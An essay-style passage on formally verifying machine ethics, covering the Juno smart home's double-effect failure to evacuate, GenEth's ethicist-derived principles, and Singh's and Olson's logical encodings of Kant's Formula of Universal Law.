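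In the emergency landing, the aircraft may have up to four plans:

- land in a field with overhead power lines, which risks damage to infrastructure and to objects on the ground and so violates the principle about property;
- land in a field with people in it, which violates the principle about people;
- land on an empty public road, which risks damage to infrastructure and violates the principle about property;
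- land in an empty field, which violates nothing.

The model checker went through the possible combinations of available plans and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field. A separate search did not fix the plans' consequences and instead tried every combination of violated principles. Another varied whether the plans succeeded. In these two searches, the aircraft always made the least unethical choice.

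The landing scenario provides some validation. Someone who has never seen the ranking can judge that an empty field is a better place to land than a road, so she would notice if an engineer had entered the ranking upside down. But the check covers only the distinctions that the four principles can express. The power lines and the road violate the same principle, so the ranking doesn't favour either one, even if the lines supply a hospital. The ranking also ignores how likely a harm is, so it places a plan with a slight risk to one person below a plan that is certain to destroy the aircraft and kill a herd of cattle. Some people would accept that ordering and others wouldn't, but a search over these four plans doesn't test it.

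### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher had more trouble with a smart home. It ran on Juno, a system described in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues. Juno gathers facts about its surroundings and passes them to HERA, an older ethical reasoner. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel designed HERA to judge the same situation by several ethical principles, so that a robot could hesitate and ask a person when the principles conflict (*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, 2017).

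For the smart home, the researchers chose the principle of double effect, which has roots in Catholic theology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle sometimes permits causing harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good.

In the example, it is night and the house is on fire. The house can turn on the lights and can attempt an evacuation. The model has a set of mechanisms, which specify what brings about what. Here ":=" means "is true exactly when":

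- lights on := the house turns on the lights
- people can see := lights on, or daylight
- people leave := evacuation attempt, and people can see
- people are safe := people leave, or there is no danger
- danger := fire

The lights being on has a utility of −1, because they use up resources, and people being safe has a utility of +10. The model also lists what each act is intended to achieve. The evacuation attempt is intended to make people leave, and turning on the lights is intended to make the lights be on. An act is permissible if it meets five conditions:

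1. The act itself has a utility of at least 0.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least 0.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above 0.
4. No consequence with negative utility is a causal means to one with positive utility.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than 0.

One thing causes another, in this model, if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

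The designers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate. The utilities add up to −1 + 10 = +9, which satisfies condition 5, but a plan has to meet all five conditions. Dennis and Fisher trace the failure to condition 4. Without the lights, people couldn't see to leave, so they wouldn't be safe. The lights are therefore a means to safety, and because they have a utility of −1, the plan is impermissible. When no act is permissible, Juno does nothing by default.

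The plan fails two more conditions, at least in Dennis and Fisher's simplified printed model. The lights being on is an intended consequence with a utility of −1, which breaks condition 2. The only other intended consequence is that people leave, which has no listed utility. If unlisted utilities are 0, none of the intended consequences is good, which breaks condition 3. Safety is worth +10, but the model doesn't list it as an intended consequence. For the same reason, the house could not evacuate people even in daylight, when nobody needs the lights.

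The wording and the formula for condition 4 also differ. The sentence forbids a bad means to a good result, but the formula requires anything a bad consequence causes to be bad too, which also rules out bad means to neutral results. Lindner and colleagues have a formula for the same condition that avoids this. The definition of the model also allows only one act at a time, while the plan needs two. Dennis and Fisher may have introduced some of these slips when they simplified the model for publication. The slips are easy to overlook because condition 4 is enough to explain why the house did not evacuate, so a reader has little reason to look for another explanation. HERA's model checker records which conditions an act meets and which it breaks, and a full record like this would have listed all three failures.

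### Was the principle or the encoding at fault?

The researchers behind Juno could not agree on how to repair the example. One of them was Martin Bentzen, and the model was based on his formal version of double effect from *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016).

Dennis and Fisher now lean towards moving the −1 to the consumption of resources, a further consequence of the lights being on. Using electricity doesn't itself help anyone to see, so the negative utility would belong to a side effect instead of a means. Dennis and colleagues had already assigned the −1 to electricity in one of their examples. Moving it would satisfy conditions 2 and 4 but not condition 3, since leaving the house would still have no positive utility. The designers would also have to list safety as an intended consequence of both acts.

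| Condition | Model as printed | Cost moved to electricity | Cost moved and safety intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Act not bad in itself | met | met | met |
| 2. No bad consequence intended | broken | met | met |
| 3. Some good consequence intended | broken | broken | met |
| 4. No bad means to a good result | broken | met | met |
| 5. Positive total | met (+9) | met (+9) | met (+9) |

Whether moving the negative utility of the lights is enough depends on the other utilities. In the version on Dennis's slides, people leaving the house also has a utility of −1, so the move would not be enough, because leaving the house would itself be a bad means to safety. The Juno paper avoids this problem by setting the utility of leaving to 0 during a fire.

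Moving the cost seems to be the right repair for the electricity, which would mean the fault was in the encoding. Double effect is about harm, and leaving the lights on for a few minutes hardly harms anyone. The designers used negative numbers for both harms and running costs, but the principle treats the two differently. The doubt is formal because the designers could settle it by explaining what they meant by −1.

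The case would be harder if the house had to wake people up. In one of the Juno examples, being awake at night has a utility of −1 and negatively affects the residents. If the double-effect model used that number, waking people to get them out would break condition 4, and this time the harm would fall on the people being rescued. Anyone who finds it absurd to let people burn rather than wake them is objecting on normative grounds to the principle, at least in a form that forbids even trivial harm as a means.

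A designer could repeat the repair by moving the negative utility from being awake to being tired the next day, but the same move would also permit conduct that double effect is supposed to forbid. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot whose job is to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. The robot tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him, and he starts exercising. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his health +5. The lie breaks condition 4, because the false belief is what gets him to exercise. But if a designer moved the −1 to Mr Smith's embarrassment when he finds out, the lie would meet all five conditions.

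Philosophers face a similar difficulty, called the problem of closeness. A person can describe what she intends so narrowly that almost any harm counts as a side effect. Deciding where to assign the −1 is therefore partly a moral question about what makes deceiving someone bad. Lindner and colleagues consider assigning it to the lie itself, which makes the lie fail condition 1. Someone who thinks lying is wrong regardless of its consequences might assign it this way.

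The definition of a cause can matter just as much. In another of their examples, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest person into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this, though many people would call it a clear case of harming someone as a means. The victim would have drowned anyway, so by the model's definition throwing him overboard does not cause his death. A model checker can confirm that this verdict follows from the definition, but someone still has to judge whether the definition is a good account of causation.

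Lindner and colleagues also represent uncertainty about values. The robot keeps several models of the same situation and gives each a probability. Its belief that an act is permissible is the total probability of the models in which the principle permits the act. In their example, the robot starts out uncertain whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. Its initial belief that killing three people is permissible under double effect is 0.5. After it observes people praising a cake and condemning a death, that belief falls to 0.2.

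The designers of the smart home could handle their disagreement in the same way. If they gave the repaired model a probability of 0.7 and the original 0.3, the house would assign a probability of 0.7 to the evacuation being permissible. That probability doesn't reflect the stakes. If the house acted only on probabilities above 0.9, it would leave people in a fire because its designers disagreed about how to count electricity. Expected choiceworthiness would work better here because it accounts for how bad each mistake would be.

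### Can stakeholders sign off on an encoding?

Writing values into a machine explicitly has the advantage that stakeholders, the people with an interest in how it behaves, can read them. Dennis and Fisher published the smart home example to refute some researchers' view that a system is "correct by construction" and needs no further verification if stakeholders sign off on the values and their order of priority.

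Stakeholders could have read every line of the model and agreed with it, since lights use up resources, people need light to see at night, and nobody should use bad means to good ends. The failure to evacuate follows only from all the lines together. The designers missed it because, as they admit, they had not fully understood the conditions for double effect. Translating the model into plain English would not have helped much, since the English sentences look just as harmless. Searching for contradictory or circular rules, two of the faults on Dyoub and Lisi's list, would not have helped either, because the rules are consistent.

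Stakeholders would do better to sign off on verdicts. The smart home can do or not do each of two acts, there may or may not be a fire, and it may be day or night. These 16 combinations fit on a page, and any resident would notice the line where the house does nothing during a fire. But the list doubles with every yes-or-no fact the designers add, and twenty such facts give more than a million combinations. For a larger system, people can only state the verdicts they care about most and have a model checker search the combinations.

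Sign-off is still useful because it records who made the moral choices. Dennis and colleagues ask whom the designers consult as stakeholders, whom they leave out, and when society's values should override those of individuals. For example, a resident might be happy with a house that never wakes her, but the fire service would not be. Dennis and Fisher add that some systems may learn their users' values over time and end up applying values that nobody signed off on. They suggest that such a system could re-check itself against standard scenarios as it runs.

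### What the proof about the fire covers

Dennis and colleagues did state the verdict they cared about most as a formula and proved it for Juno:

□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate)).

The box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually". B stands for what the agent believes and D for what it attempts to do. The formula means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the house.

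The proof had to cover changing contexts because Juno's values depend on them. At night, being able to see has no value unless people are awake. If a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents, quiet children have positive utility. Users may also change these settings as their attitudes change. The model checker analysed all possible combinations and sequences of contexts, including the fire breaking out at Christmas while the children were playing a video game. If a user's new settings violated the property, the model checker could show her the situation in which this happened.

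The result holds for two agents, one utilitarian and the other based on Kant's rule against using people merely as means. Dennis and colleagues report no such proof for a double-effect agent. The utilitarian agent turns on the games console to keep noisy children quiet whether the parent wants to wrap presents or watch television. The Kantian agent does so only when the parent is wrapping presents, because the children benefit from the presents and so are not merely a means to someone else's end. But this Kantian rule can only veto acts, so on an ordinary evening with quiet children it gives no reason to turn on the lights rather than evacuate the house. The researchers therefore let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the acts the Kantian one did not veto. The proof that the Kantian agent evacuates thus depends on a utilitarian preference for evacuating.

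The formula is also weaker than it looks, because it requires only an attempt to evacuate. In the smart home model, an attempt in the dark gets nobody out, yet an agent that left the lights off and attempted the evacuation would satisfy the formula. So would an agent that waited an hour, because "eventually" sets no deadline. If the smoke detector is broken, the agent has no belief about a fire and the formula requires nothing of it.

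A stronger property is that everyone is outside within three minutes of a fire starting. To prove it, we would have to model the detector, the stairs and the residents as well as the program, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model. The weaker formula is still worth proving, because the house in Dennis and Fisher's example would have failed it.

### Comparing a machine's verdicts with those of ethicists

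Someone has to supply the correct verdicts for checks like these. Anderson and Anderson (2014) get them from ethicists. Their program, GenEth, derives a principle from individual cases on which ethicists agree, so nobody has to write the principle in advance.

An ethicist describes a choice between two actions, identifies the features that matter and picks the better action. The program gives each action a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. In one set of cases, a car can take control from its driver. If the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, taking control scores +1 for staying in the lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, and leaving the driver alone scores the reverse. Subtracting the second action's scores from the first's gives +2 for the lane and −2 for autonomy, and the ethicist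 prefers taking control.

GenEth starts with a principle so general that it supports every action over every other. The program then narrows the principle until it supports every action the ethicist preferred and none the ethicist rejected. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature that distinguishes them or allow a wider range of numbers. This check on the case descriptions is useful because it can reveal that the program has no term for something that mattered to the ethicist.

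GenEth used six driving cases to derive a principle with five clauses, any of which is enough to make one action preferable to another. One clause is met if the action does better at staying in the lane, and another if it does better at preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and hold the lane. The lane clause favours holding the lane and the harm clause favours swerving, so each action is preferable to the other under the principle, which in GenEth means that they are equally good.

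Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything a driving system must handle and that more cases would refine the principle. Adding the case of the child would force the program to tighten the clause about lanes. But their informal summary of the principle is that staying in one's lane is important, that drivers should avoid collisions and harm to people, and that speeding is acceptable only when it might save a life. An ethicist could approve that summary without suspecting that the principle gives neither the child nor the lane priority.

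Anderson and Anderson evaluated the principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Like Alan Turing's proposed test, it compares a machine with a person, and the machine passes if enough of its moral verdicts match an ethicist's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions in four areas: reminding patients to take medication, asking patients to reconsider a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. They disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment.

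One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, with individual scores between 75% and 89%. About 60% of the questions, including six of the eight on driving, were cases the program had learned from. The principle fits those cases by design, so agreement on them shows that other ethicists share the verdicts that went into the program. Only the remaining 11 or so questions test whether the principle gives acceptable verdicts on new cases. Since each case compares two actions, guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

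Anderson and Anderson expect ethicists to agree with the system more often if the questions bring out the ethical features more clearly. That is probably true, but the test would lose some of its value. An ethicist who disagrees with the system after reading an ordinary description may have noticed something missing from its list of features. She is less likely to notice it if the question directs her to the features on the list.

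Comparing a program's verdicts with those of ethicists can expose faults that a model checker cannot, because ethicists judge by their own understanding of what is right rather than by the encoding. The rule "never assert what you believe to be false" would fail such a test as soon as someone included a question about a palter, a true statement meant to mislead. When an ethicist disagrees with the program, however, nobody can tell from the score alone whether the fault is in the principle, the encoding, the case description or the ethicist's own judgement. A program that agrees with ethicists on 28 questions could also get the 29th badly wrong, whereas the search over Asimov's laws tried every combination of two or three tasks. The two methods work well together because ethicists can supply verdicts for a few dozen scenarios, and a model checker can then confirm that the program's output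 matches each verdict in every variation that the model allows.

Anderson and Anderson think that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply to such views that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension, as in the debate over active and passive euthanasia, and that keeping machines idle gives up the good they could do. The smart home is a difficult case for Anderson and Anderson because its designers agreed that the house should evacuate, but not on which model would make that permissible, and doing nothing until they had settled the matter would have been the worst choice in a fire.

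## How can one tell whether a formula says what Kant meant?

A programmer who encodes a particular philosopher's theory can check the program against the philosopher's text as well as against ethicists' verdicts. Researchers have made several attempts to encode Kant's ethics because its central principle, the Categorical Imperative, looks like a formal test. Its best-known version, the Formula of Universal Law, requires people to act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "I will make a false promise to get some money". The formula doesn't mention promising or killing, so a machine might be able to apply it without a list of forbidden acts.

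In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), Lindner and Bentzen encode Kant's rule against using people merely as means. They want to show that their own interpretation is useful in machine ethics, and they don't try to get close to a correct reading of Kant. They also describe formalising the universal law as, in effect, an open problem. Two later researchers have tried to solve it, and both do aim to capture Kant's test.

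### Three readings of "contradiction"

Kant's example is a man who needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, knowing that he can't. He should imagine a world in which everyone in need does this. Nobody there would believe such promises, and Kant concludes that such a law would make "the promise itself and the end to be accomplished by it" impossible. So the man can't will his maxim as a universal law without contradiction. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, compares three accounts of where the contradiction lies.

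On the logical reading, the man is trying to conceive of something inconceivable. The practice of promising to repay would die out if everyone abused it, so he is imagining making a kind of promise that no longer exists. This reading works for acts that depend on a convention, but not for killing, which depends only on the laws of nature. Suppose a mother decides to kill any child who cries a lot at night, so that she can sleep. A world where every mother does this is horrible but conceivable.

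On the teleological reading, acts and instincts have natural purposes, and a maxim fails if its universal adoption would make an act or instinct unfit for its purpose. The purpose of promising might be to create trust, which universal false promising would destroy. But the man may not care about trust, and if nothing commits him to that purpose, he can consistently will a world without trust.

Korsgaard prefers the practical reading, on which the man defeats his own purpose. He wills to get money by promising, but he also wills a world in which nobody can get money that way. His lie works only because other people are usually honest, so the test rules out making an exception of oneself. It also rules out some violence, such as the runner-up for a job killing the successful candidate. If everyone got jobs this way, the next person to want the job would kill the new holder. Wanting a job includes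 wanting to be secure in it, so murder would no longer serve the killer's purpose.

The practical reading has gaps too. Someone who kills out of hatred wants only an immediate result, and would still get it if everyone did the same. Korsgaard thinks the right kind of contradiction would be difficult to find here, and she finds none in the case of suicide.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) and *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) both encode the practical reading. Singh calls this reading canonical and thinks Kantians have almost settled the debate, but Olson reports that philosophers are divided. Korsgaard found language in Kant to support all three readings and thought he might not have noticed the differences between them. If he didn't, the question of what he meant may have no single answer. Korsgaard's own interpretation is definite enough to compare with a formula, but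 a formula that matches it is faithful to Kant only if she is right about him.

### Singh's encoding

Singh worked in Isabelle, adding about 100 lines of code to an existing deontic logic. The logic is dyadic, which means that its obligations are relative to a context: O{A|B} reads "A is obligatory in context B". The main definitions, in words, are these:

- A maxim has three parts: in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. An example is the maxim of making a false promise to repay a loan (A) when short of cash (C), in order to get money easily (G).
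- A person wills a maxim if she does A in every possible world where C holds.
- A maxim is effective for a person if, in every world, G is true exactly when she wills the maxim.
- A maxim is not universalisable if it is not effective when everyone wills it.
- The axiom, which stands for Kant's formula, is that a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalisable.

Effectiveness is stricter here than in Korsgaard's account. She asks whether an act would still work as a means to the goal. The words "exactly when" also require that the goal fail whenever the person does not will the maxim. A hungry man who buys bread in order to eat could have eaten soup instead, so his maxim is not effective by this definition, even though buying bread would still work if everyone did it.

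Isabelle includes a program called Nitpick, which searches for small models, or situations in which a set of formulas are all true. Singh first ran it on the logic without the axiom. It found a situation with one person and one world in which Kant's formula is false, so the base logic does not already imply the formula. With the axiom added, Nitpick found a model with two people and one world in which all the axioms hold, so they don't contradict each other. If they did, the system could prove anything, including both that murder is wrong and that it is obligatory.

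Singh found that the axiom is inconsistent unless it excludes ill-formed maxims, whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". The inconsistency probably arises because forbidding this maxim would require someone who is eating breakfast not to be eating it. That is impossible, and the base logic includes the principle that people can do whatever they ought to do.

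Singh takes this as evidence that automated ethics can help philosophers. A principle of doing X when one is doing X can't guide action, so it is the wrong kind of thing for Kant's test to evaluate, and Singh found no earlier discussion of the point. That seems right, although Nitpick exposed a fault in one encoding. With another definition of willing, the inconsistency might never have appeared, and nobody would have looked for an explanation.

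### Eight tests of faithfulness

As with Gewirth's argument, a checked proof establishes only what follows from the formulas. To judge whether the formulas express Kant's principle, Singh listed eight properties that an encoding should have and used Isabelle to prove or refute each one for three systems, including the base logic alone, as a control, and a version that Moshe Kroy published in 1976. In Kroy's version, an act that is permissible for one person is permissible for everyone.

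| Property | Base logic | Kroy's version | Singh's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds something to the base logic | no | yes | yes |
| Obligations apply to all people alike | no | yes | yes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | no | no | yes |
| A duty to do A and B equals a duty to do A and a duty to do B | no | no | yes |
| Forbids acts that not everyone could do | no | no | yes |
| Represents maxims, not just acts | no | no | yes |
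| Can forbid acts that rely on a convention, such as false promising | no | no | yes |
| Can forbid natural acts, such as murder | no | no | yes |

The table gives good reason to prefer Singh's version to Kroy's. Kroy's applies to acts and has no place for the agent's purpose, which the practical reading requires. Olson describes Kroy's formalisation differently, as a Golden Rule about not doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. So people can disagree about what a principle means even after someone has put it into symbols.

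The perfect score is weaker evidence because Singh checked the encoding against the tests while writing it, as in test-driven development. It therefore passes partly by design, just as GenEth's principles fitted the cases it had learned from. The tests also overlap. Singh proves that the fourth property in the table implies the third, so any version that passes the fourth test also passes the third.

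Some of the tests draw on moral intuition as well as on Kant. Singh defends the fourth property as intuitive, but someone who thinks duties can clash would consider it a flaw in a theory. Almost everyone believes murder is wrong, so an encoding that forbids it could be a decent moral theory without being Kant's.

None of the eight tests requires an encoding to permit anything. Three of them concern what it forbids, and a system that forbade every maxim would pass all three.

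### Right verdicts without the intended reasons

Singh does look at permissions in two well-known puzzles about lying. Critics say that Kant's ban on lies would also rule out jokes. Korsgaard replies that a joke, unlike a lie, doesn't depend on deception. Singh defines a lie as a maxim of knowingly uttering a falsehood for a goal that requires someone to believe it, and a joke as the same act for a goal that doesn't require belief. Singh also assumes a "convention of trust", by which nobody believes a falsehood that everyone utters. Isabelle then proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

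In the other puzzle, a murderer called Bill comes to the door and asks whether Sara, his intended victim, is at home. Critics argue that if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the lies. Korsgaard replies that Bill has to hide his intentions, so he supposes that whoever answers the door doesn't know what he is planning. He would therefore believe the lie even if everyone lied to known murderers. Singh represents this argument with assumptions about what people believe and notice, and uses Isabelle to prove that the lie is permissible.

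The proof reaches the same verdict as Korsgaard but doesn't use her argument. It takes one line and cites two assumptions, that the murderer's own maxim is well-formed and that the murderer is at the door. It doesn't cite the Formula of Universal Law. According to a comment in the proof, it doesn't use the common-sense assumptions either, because they are too weak to generate a prohibition.

The proof that lying is prohibited is also odd. Its steps explicitly use only three assumptions: that the maxim has three parts, that it is well-formed and that its circumstances always hold. They don't use the assumption that the maxim is a lie or the convention of trust. The proof about joking starts with the same three assumptions, so the same steps would show that joking is prohibited. Since Isabelle proved that joking is permissible, the assumptions about jokes must contradict each other.

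The cause seems to be the definition of a well-formed maxim. Singh intended it to mean that the circumstances don't contain the act or the goal. The printed formula negates two statements in every world, "if the circumstances hold, the person does the act" and "if the circumstances hold, the goal is achieved". In standard logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A maxim is therefore well-formed for a person only if, in every world, the circumstances hold, she doesn't do the act and the goal isn't achieved. Nitpick's countermodel with one person and one world has this form.

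Under this definition, no one ever wills a maxim that is well-formed for them. The statement "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" is then true by default, because its first part is false. Every well-formed maxim is therefore prohibited, whether it concerns lying, joking or giving to charity.

The definition is probably easy to repair. It should require only that in some world the circumstances hold without the act, and that in some world they hold without the goal. The argument about lying then works as Singh intended. If everyone utters the falsehood, nobody believes it, and the liar's goal fails. The other two proofs would need more work, because the axiom gives a condition for prohibiting a maxim but none for permitting one. Permissions are also harder to confirm than prohibitions. Someone would also have to run Nitpick again on the new definition.

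The eight tests could not have exposed this fault. The consistency check that Singh prints could not have either, since it covers the axioms but not the extra assumptions in each proof. An engineer could find such faults by running the model finder on the assumptions of every proof. She could also delete an assumption that ought to matter, such as the convention of trust. If the proof still succeeds, the verdict doesn't depend on the reason people would give for it.

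### Olson's logic

In April 2026 Olson published a logic called FULL, for Formula of the Universal Law Logic, which represents purposes and causes directly. A maxim has the form For(act, purpose), read as "I will do this act to achieve this purpose". The main rules are:

- If an act causes a result, then the result is true whenever someone does the act.
- Nobody wills both something and its opposite.
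- Whoever wills something wills everything that follows from it.
- Whoever wills anything is alive.
- Whoever acts on a maxim does the act and wills the purpose, and the act causes the purpose.

The universalising step replaces the names in a maxim with variables. The agent and anyone named in the purpose become "everyone", and anyone else named in the act becomes "someone". In Olson's example, Karli considers making a false promise to Jan in order to have money to travel. The universal law of her maxim is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. A maxim is permissible exactly when an agent can will both the maxim and its universal law without contradiction, given the background facts.

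The proof about false promising needs three background facts:

- **B1:** Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2:** Promising to repay gets a person travel money only if the other person believes the promise.
- **B3:** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

It then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law, that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.
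2. By B1, there is such a person, so Karli wills a world in which someone makes a false promise.
3. By B3, she wills a world in which nobody believes promises to repay.
4. By B2, she wills a world in which promising to repay doesn't get anyone travel money.
5. A false promise is a kind of promise, so she wills that her false promise to Jan does not get her travel money. Since her will is consistent, she does not will that it does.
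6. She also wills to act on her maxim, so she wills that her false promise does get her travel money.
7. Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

This looks like Korsgaard's argument, but B3 is far too strong. It implies that one false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust in every promise to repay. Lenders still lend even though some borrowers lie, and Korsgaard observes that practices can survive occasional violations. Olson acknowledges that "all" and "some" can't express this and plans to add terms for "few" and "most".

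B3 also makes the universal law unnecessary, so the proof reaches Kant's verdict without using his test. Karli's maxim is to make a false promise, so if she wills to act on it, she already wills a world that contains one. Steps 3 to 7 then follow without steps 1 and 2, and her lie would defeat itself even if she were the only liar who had ever lived. But a lone liar's lie is the most likely to work. Korsgaard thinks the lie is wrong because it exploits other people's honesty, and she insists that a contradiction in a universalised maxim is not a contradiction in the maxim itself.

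FULL also forbids honest borrowing if the background facts include that somebody once made a false promise to repay. By B3, nobody then believes such promises, and by B2, no promise gets anyone travel money, so Karli's maxim of sincerely promising to repay Jan leads to a contradiction too. A better version of B3 would be that people stop believing promises to repay once most of them are false. One lie would not be enough to trigger it, and the proof would again depend on the universal law.

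In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) leave facts like B3 to empirical evidence. In their example, someone steals a watch from a shop display because she would like it and can get away with it. Their generalisation principle allows this only if she can rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could steal while the reasons still applied to her. Researchers could ask shop owners what they would do if theft were widespread. If the owners would install security, she could no longer get away with it, so the theft is unethical. Researchers could likewise ask lenders how many false promises would make them stop lending. This approach keeps empirical doubt about B3 separate from doubt about the encoding.

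### Murder and refusing to help

Olson's proof about murder does need the universal law. Karli considers murdering Jan, the other candidate for a job, so that she can get the job and hold it securely. Two background facts are that murdering a rival achieves this only if nobody murders the murderer, and that someone else wills to have the job instead of Karli. If everyone who willed such a thing committed murder, that person would murder Karli, and her crime wouldn't secure her the job.

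The verdict depends on there being a rival. Olson justifies assuming one because Karli can never be certain there isn't. This is less convincing for Korsgaard's difficult case of killing out of hatred. If Karli kills a man simply so that he will be dead, the universal law is that everyone who wills a person's death kills that person. This law threatens Karli only if somebody wills her death. If nobody does, these facts produce no contradiction and FULL permits the killing.

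Karli's third maxim is never to help others, so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wills leisure, and nobody can live without some help, if only in infancy. If everyone who willed leisure refused to help, nobody would help Karli and she would not be alive to will anything. Kantians call this a contradiction in the will, because universal refusal would defeat something that all willing requires. In the promise and job cases, the purpose in the maxim fails, which Kantians call a contradiction in conception. A contradiction in the will gives rise to a looser duty, which here requires Karli to help sometimes and to some extent.

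Olson derives a corollary from this proof and glosses it in English as "karli must help some agent(s)". The formula is

Obl(For(Karli helps someone, Karli has leisure time)),

where Obl means "obligatory". Read according to Olson's own definitions, it requires Karli to help someone in order to have leisure. The problem lies in the definition of obligation, on which doing an act for a purpose is obligatory if omitting the act for the same purpose is impermissible. The definition would be harmless in a logic that evaluated only acts. FULL evaluates acts together with their purposes, and a duty to help people for the sake of one's own free time is hardly what Kant had in mind.

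The corollary can also lead FULL to make the same maxim both obligatory and impermissible. Suppose we add the plausible fact that helping people doesn't cause leisure. To act on the maxim of helping for leisure, Karli would have to will that helping does cause leisure, which is a contradiction, so the maxim is also impermissible. A more faithful formula would state that never helping anyone is impermissible, whatever the purpose. Olson's proof doesn't establish this, since it covers only people who refuse to help because they want leisure. Refusing in order to save money would need a separate proof.

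### Choosing a description of the act

Even a perfect encoding of Kant's test could assess only the maxims that people give it. Singh imagines a man who lies for money on a maxim that applies only to people named John Doe. If everyone adopted it, only John Does would lie and trust would survive, so the maxim passes the test, although the lie is as bad as any other. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection. Olson gives the example of describing Jan's murder as "karli destroys a collection of cells", which is true and might make the murder pass as permissible.

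A bad description can also make the test forbid something harmless. Some critics think Kant's test forbids a man to marry a man, because if all men did so there would be no more sexual reproduction. According to Singh, Kantians often reply that the critics have the wrong maxim, and that the right one is to marry a man because one loves him and wants to spend one's life with him. A machine given the critics' maxim could apply the test correctly and still forbid the marriage.

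Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent tailoring. But this makes it harder to distinguish a lie to a murderer from a lie to a friend, and people can still tailor the description of the act. Kim and colleagues instead require the most general reasons that the agent believes justify the act. The thief's reasons refer to an item in a shop, because her justification doesn't depend on the item being a watch. John Doe would presumably lie for money under any other name, so his name is not one of his reasons. An engineer can test for this kind of tailoring by changing the name and checking whether the machine still recommends the lie.

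The practical reading also suggests that the description should explain why the act achieves its purpose. Killing the other candidate might get someone a job, but destroying a collection of cells normally doesn't. The care robot's remark that the doctor has been in surgery all morning is true, but it would calm the patient because it suggests that the doctor hasn't yet seen the scan, not because it is true. A maxim that included this would be a maxim of misleading her.

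This filter doesn't catch side effects. Singh describes a military drone that could end a war sooner by bombing a weapons factory next to a hospital. The hospital plays no part in the attack's success, so a description that only explained that success would leave the hospital out.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised the general problem in 1958. O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, recalls Anscombe's example of a man who moves his arm up and down, which pumps water, poisons the supply to a villa and kills the war criminals inside. All these descriptions are true of one act. Vaccarino Bremner (2022) explains in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* that everyone can move an arm without contradiction, but the maxim of poisoning the inhabitants fails Kant's test. Anscombe concluded that the test was useless unless someone stipulated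 which descriptions count.

In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill argues that even a test this formal can guide action. She replies to Anscombe that every theory that judges acts under descriptions, including Aristotle's, has the same problem. She also replies that the problem is one for spectators, who have to choose among descriptions of an act that has already happened, whereas someone deciding what to do has no act to describe yet and is trying to shape one to fit a principle. O'Neill agrees that people need to notice the details of a situation, but she thinks this comes before the practical decision. Vaccarino Bremner objects that noticing and deciding are hard to separate, because someone who sees a scene as bullying rather than teasing already has some idea that she should step in.

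Barbara Herman, another Kantian, accepts that people need moral knowledge before they can apply the test. In childhood they learn what she calls "rules of moral salience", which help them notice features of a situation that may need moral justification. The rules don't create duties. Such a rule could lead the drone's designers to include the hospital in the maxim. O'Neill asks how much the Categorical Imperative still contributes once people have these rules. Vaccarino Bremner doubts that Herman can ground them in Kant's texts and points out that they depend on culture and education. She proposes what Kant calls reflective judgment, the ability to form a new general concept from a particular case. A person can use this ability to revise her maxims when she meets a feature they ignore.

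Each of these solutions requires judgment that neither logic contains. Singh suggests that future systems could use rules of thumb about which circumstances are morally relevant, or learn to write maxims from data. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably takes moral intuition, which the logic was meant to make less necessary. In the drone case, this judgment could decide the verdict before any proof begins. Two people could agree on Kant's formula, its encoding and every fact about the attack, and still disagree about whether the maxim should mention the hospital.

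## Can a language model check its own translation of a rule into logic?

Singh and Olson translated Kant into logic by hand. Language models can now attempt the same job. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language, could save a care centre with hundreds of rules a lot of work, but the engineers would need to know which formulas to trust.

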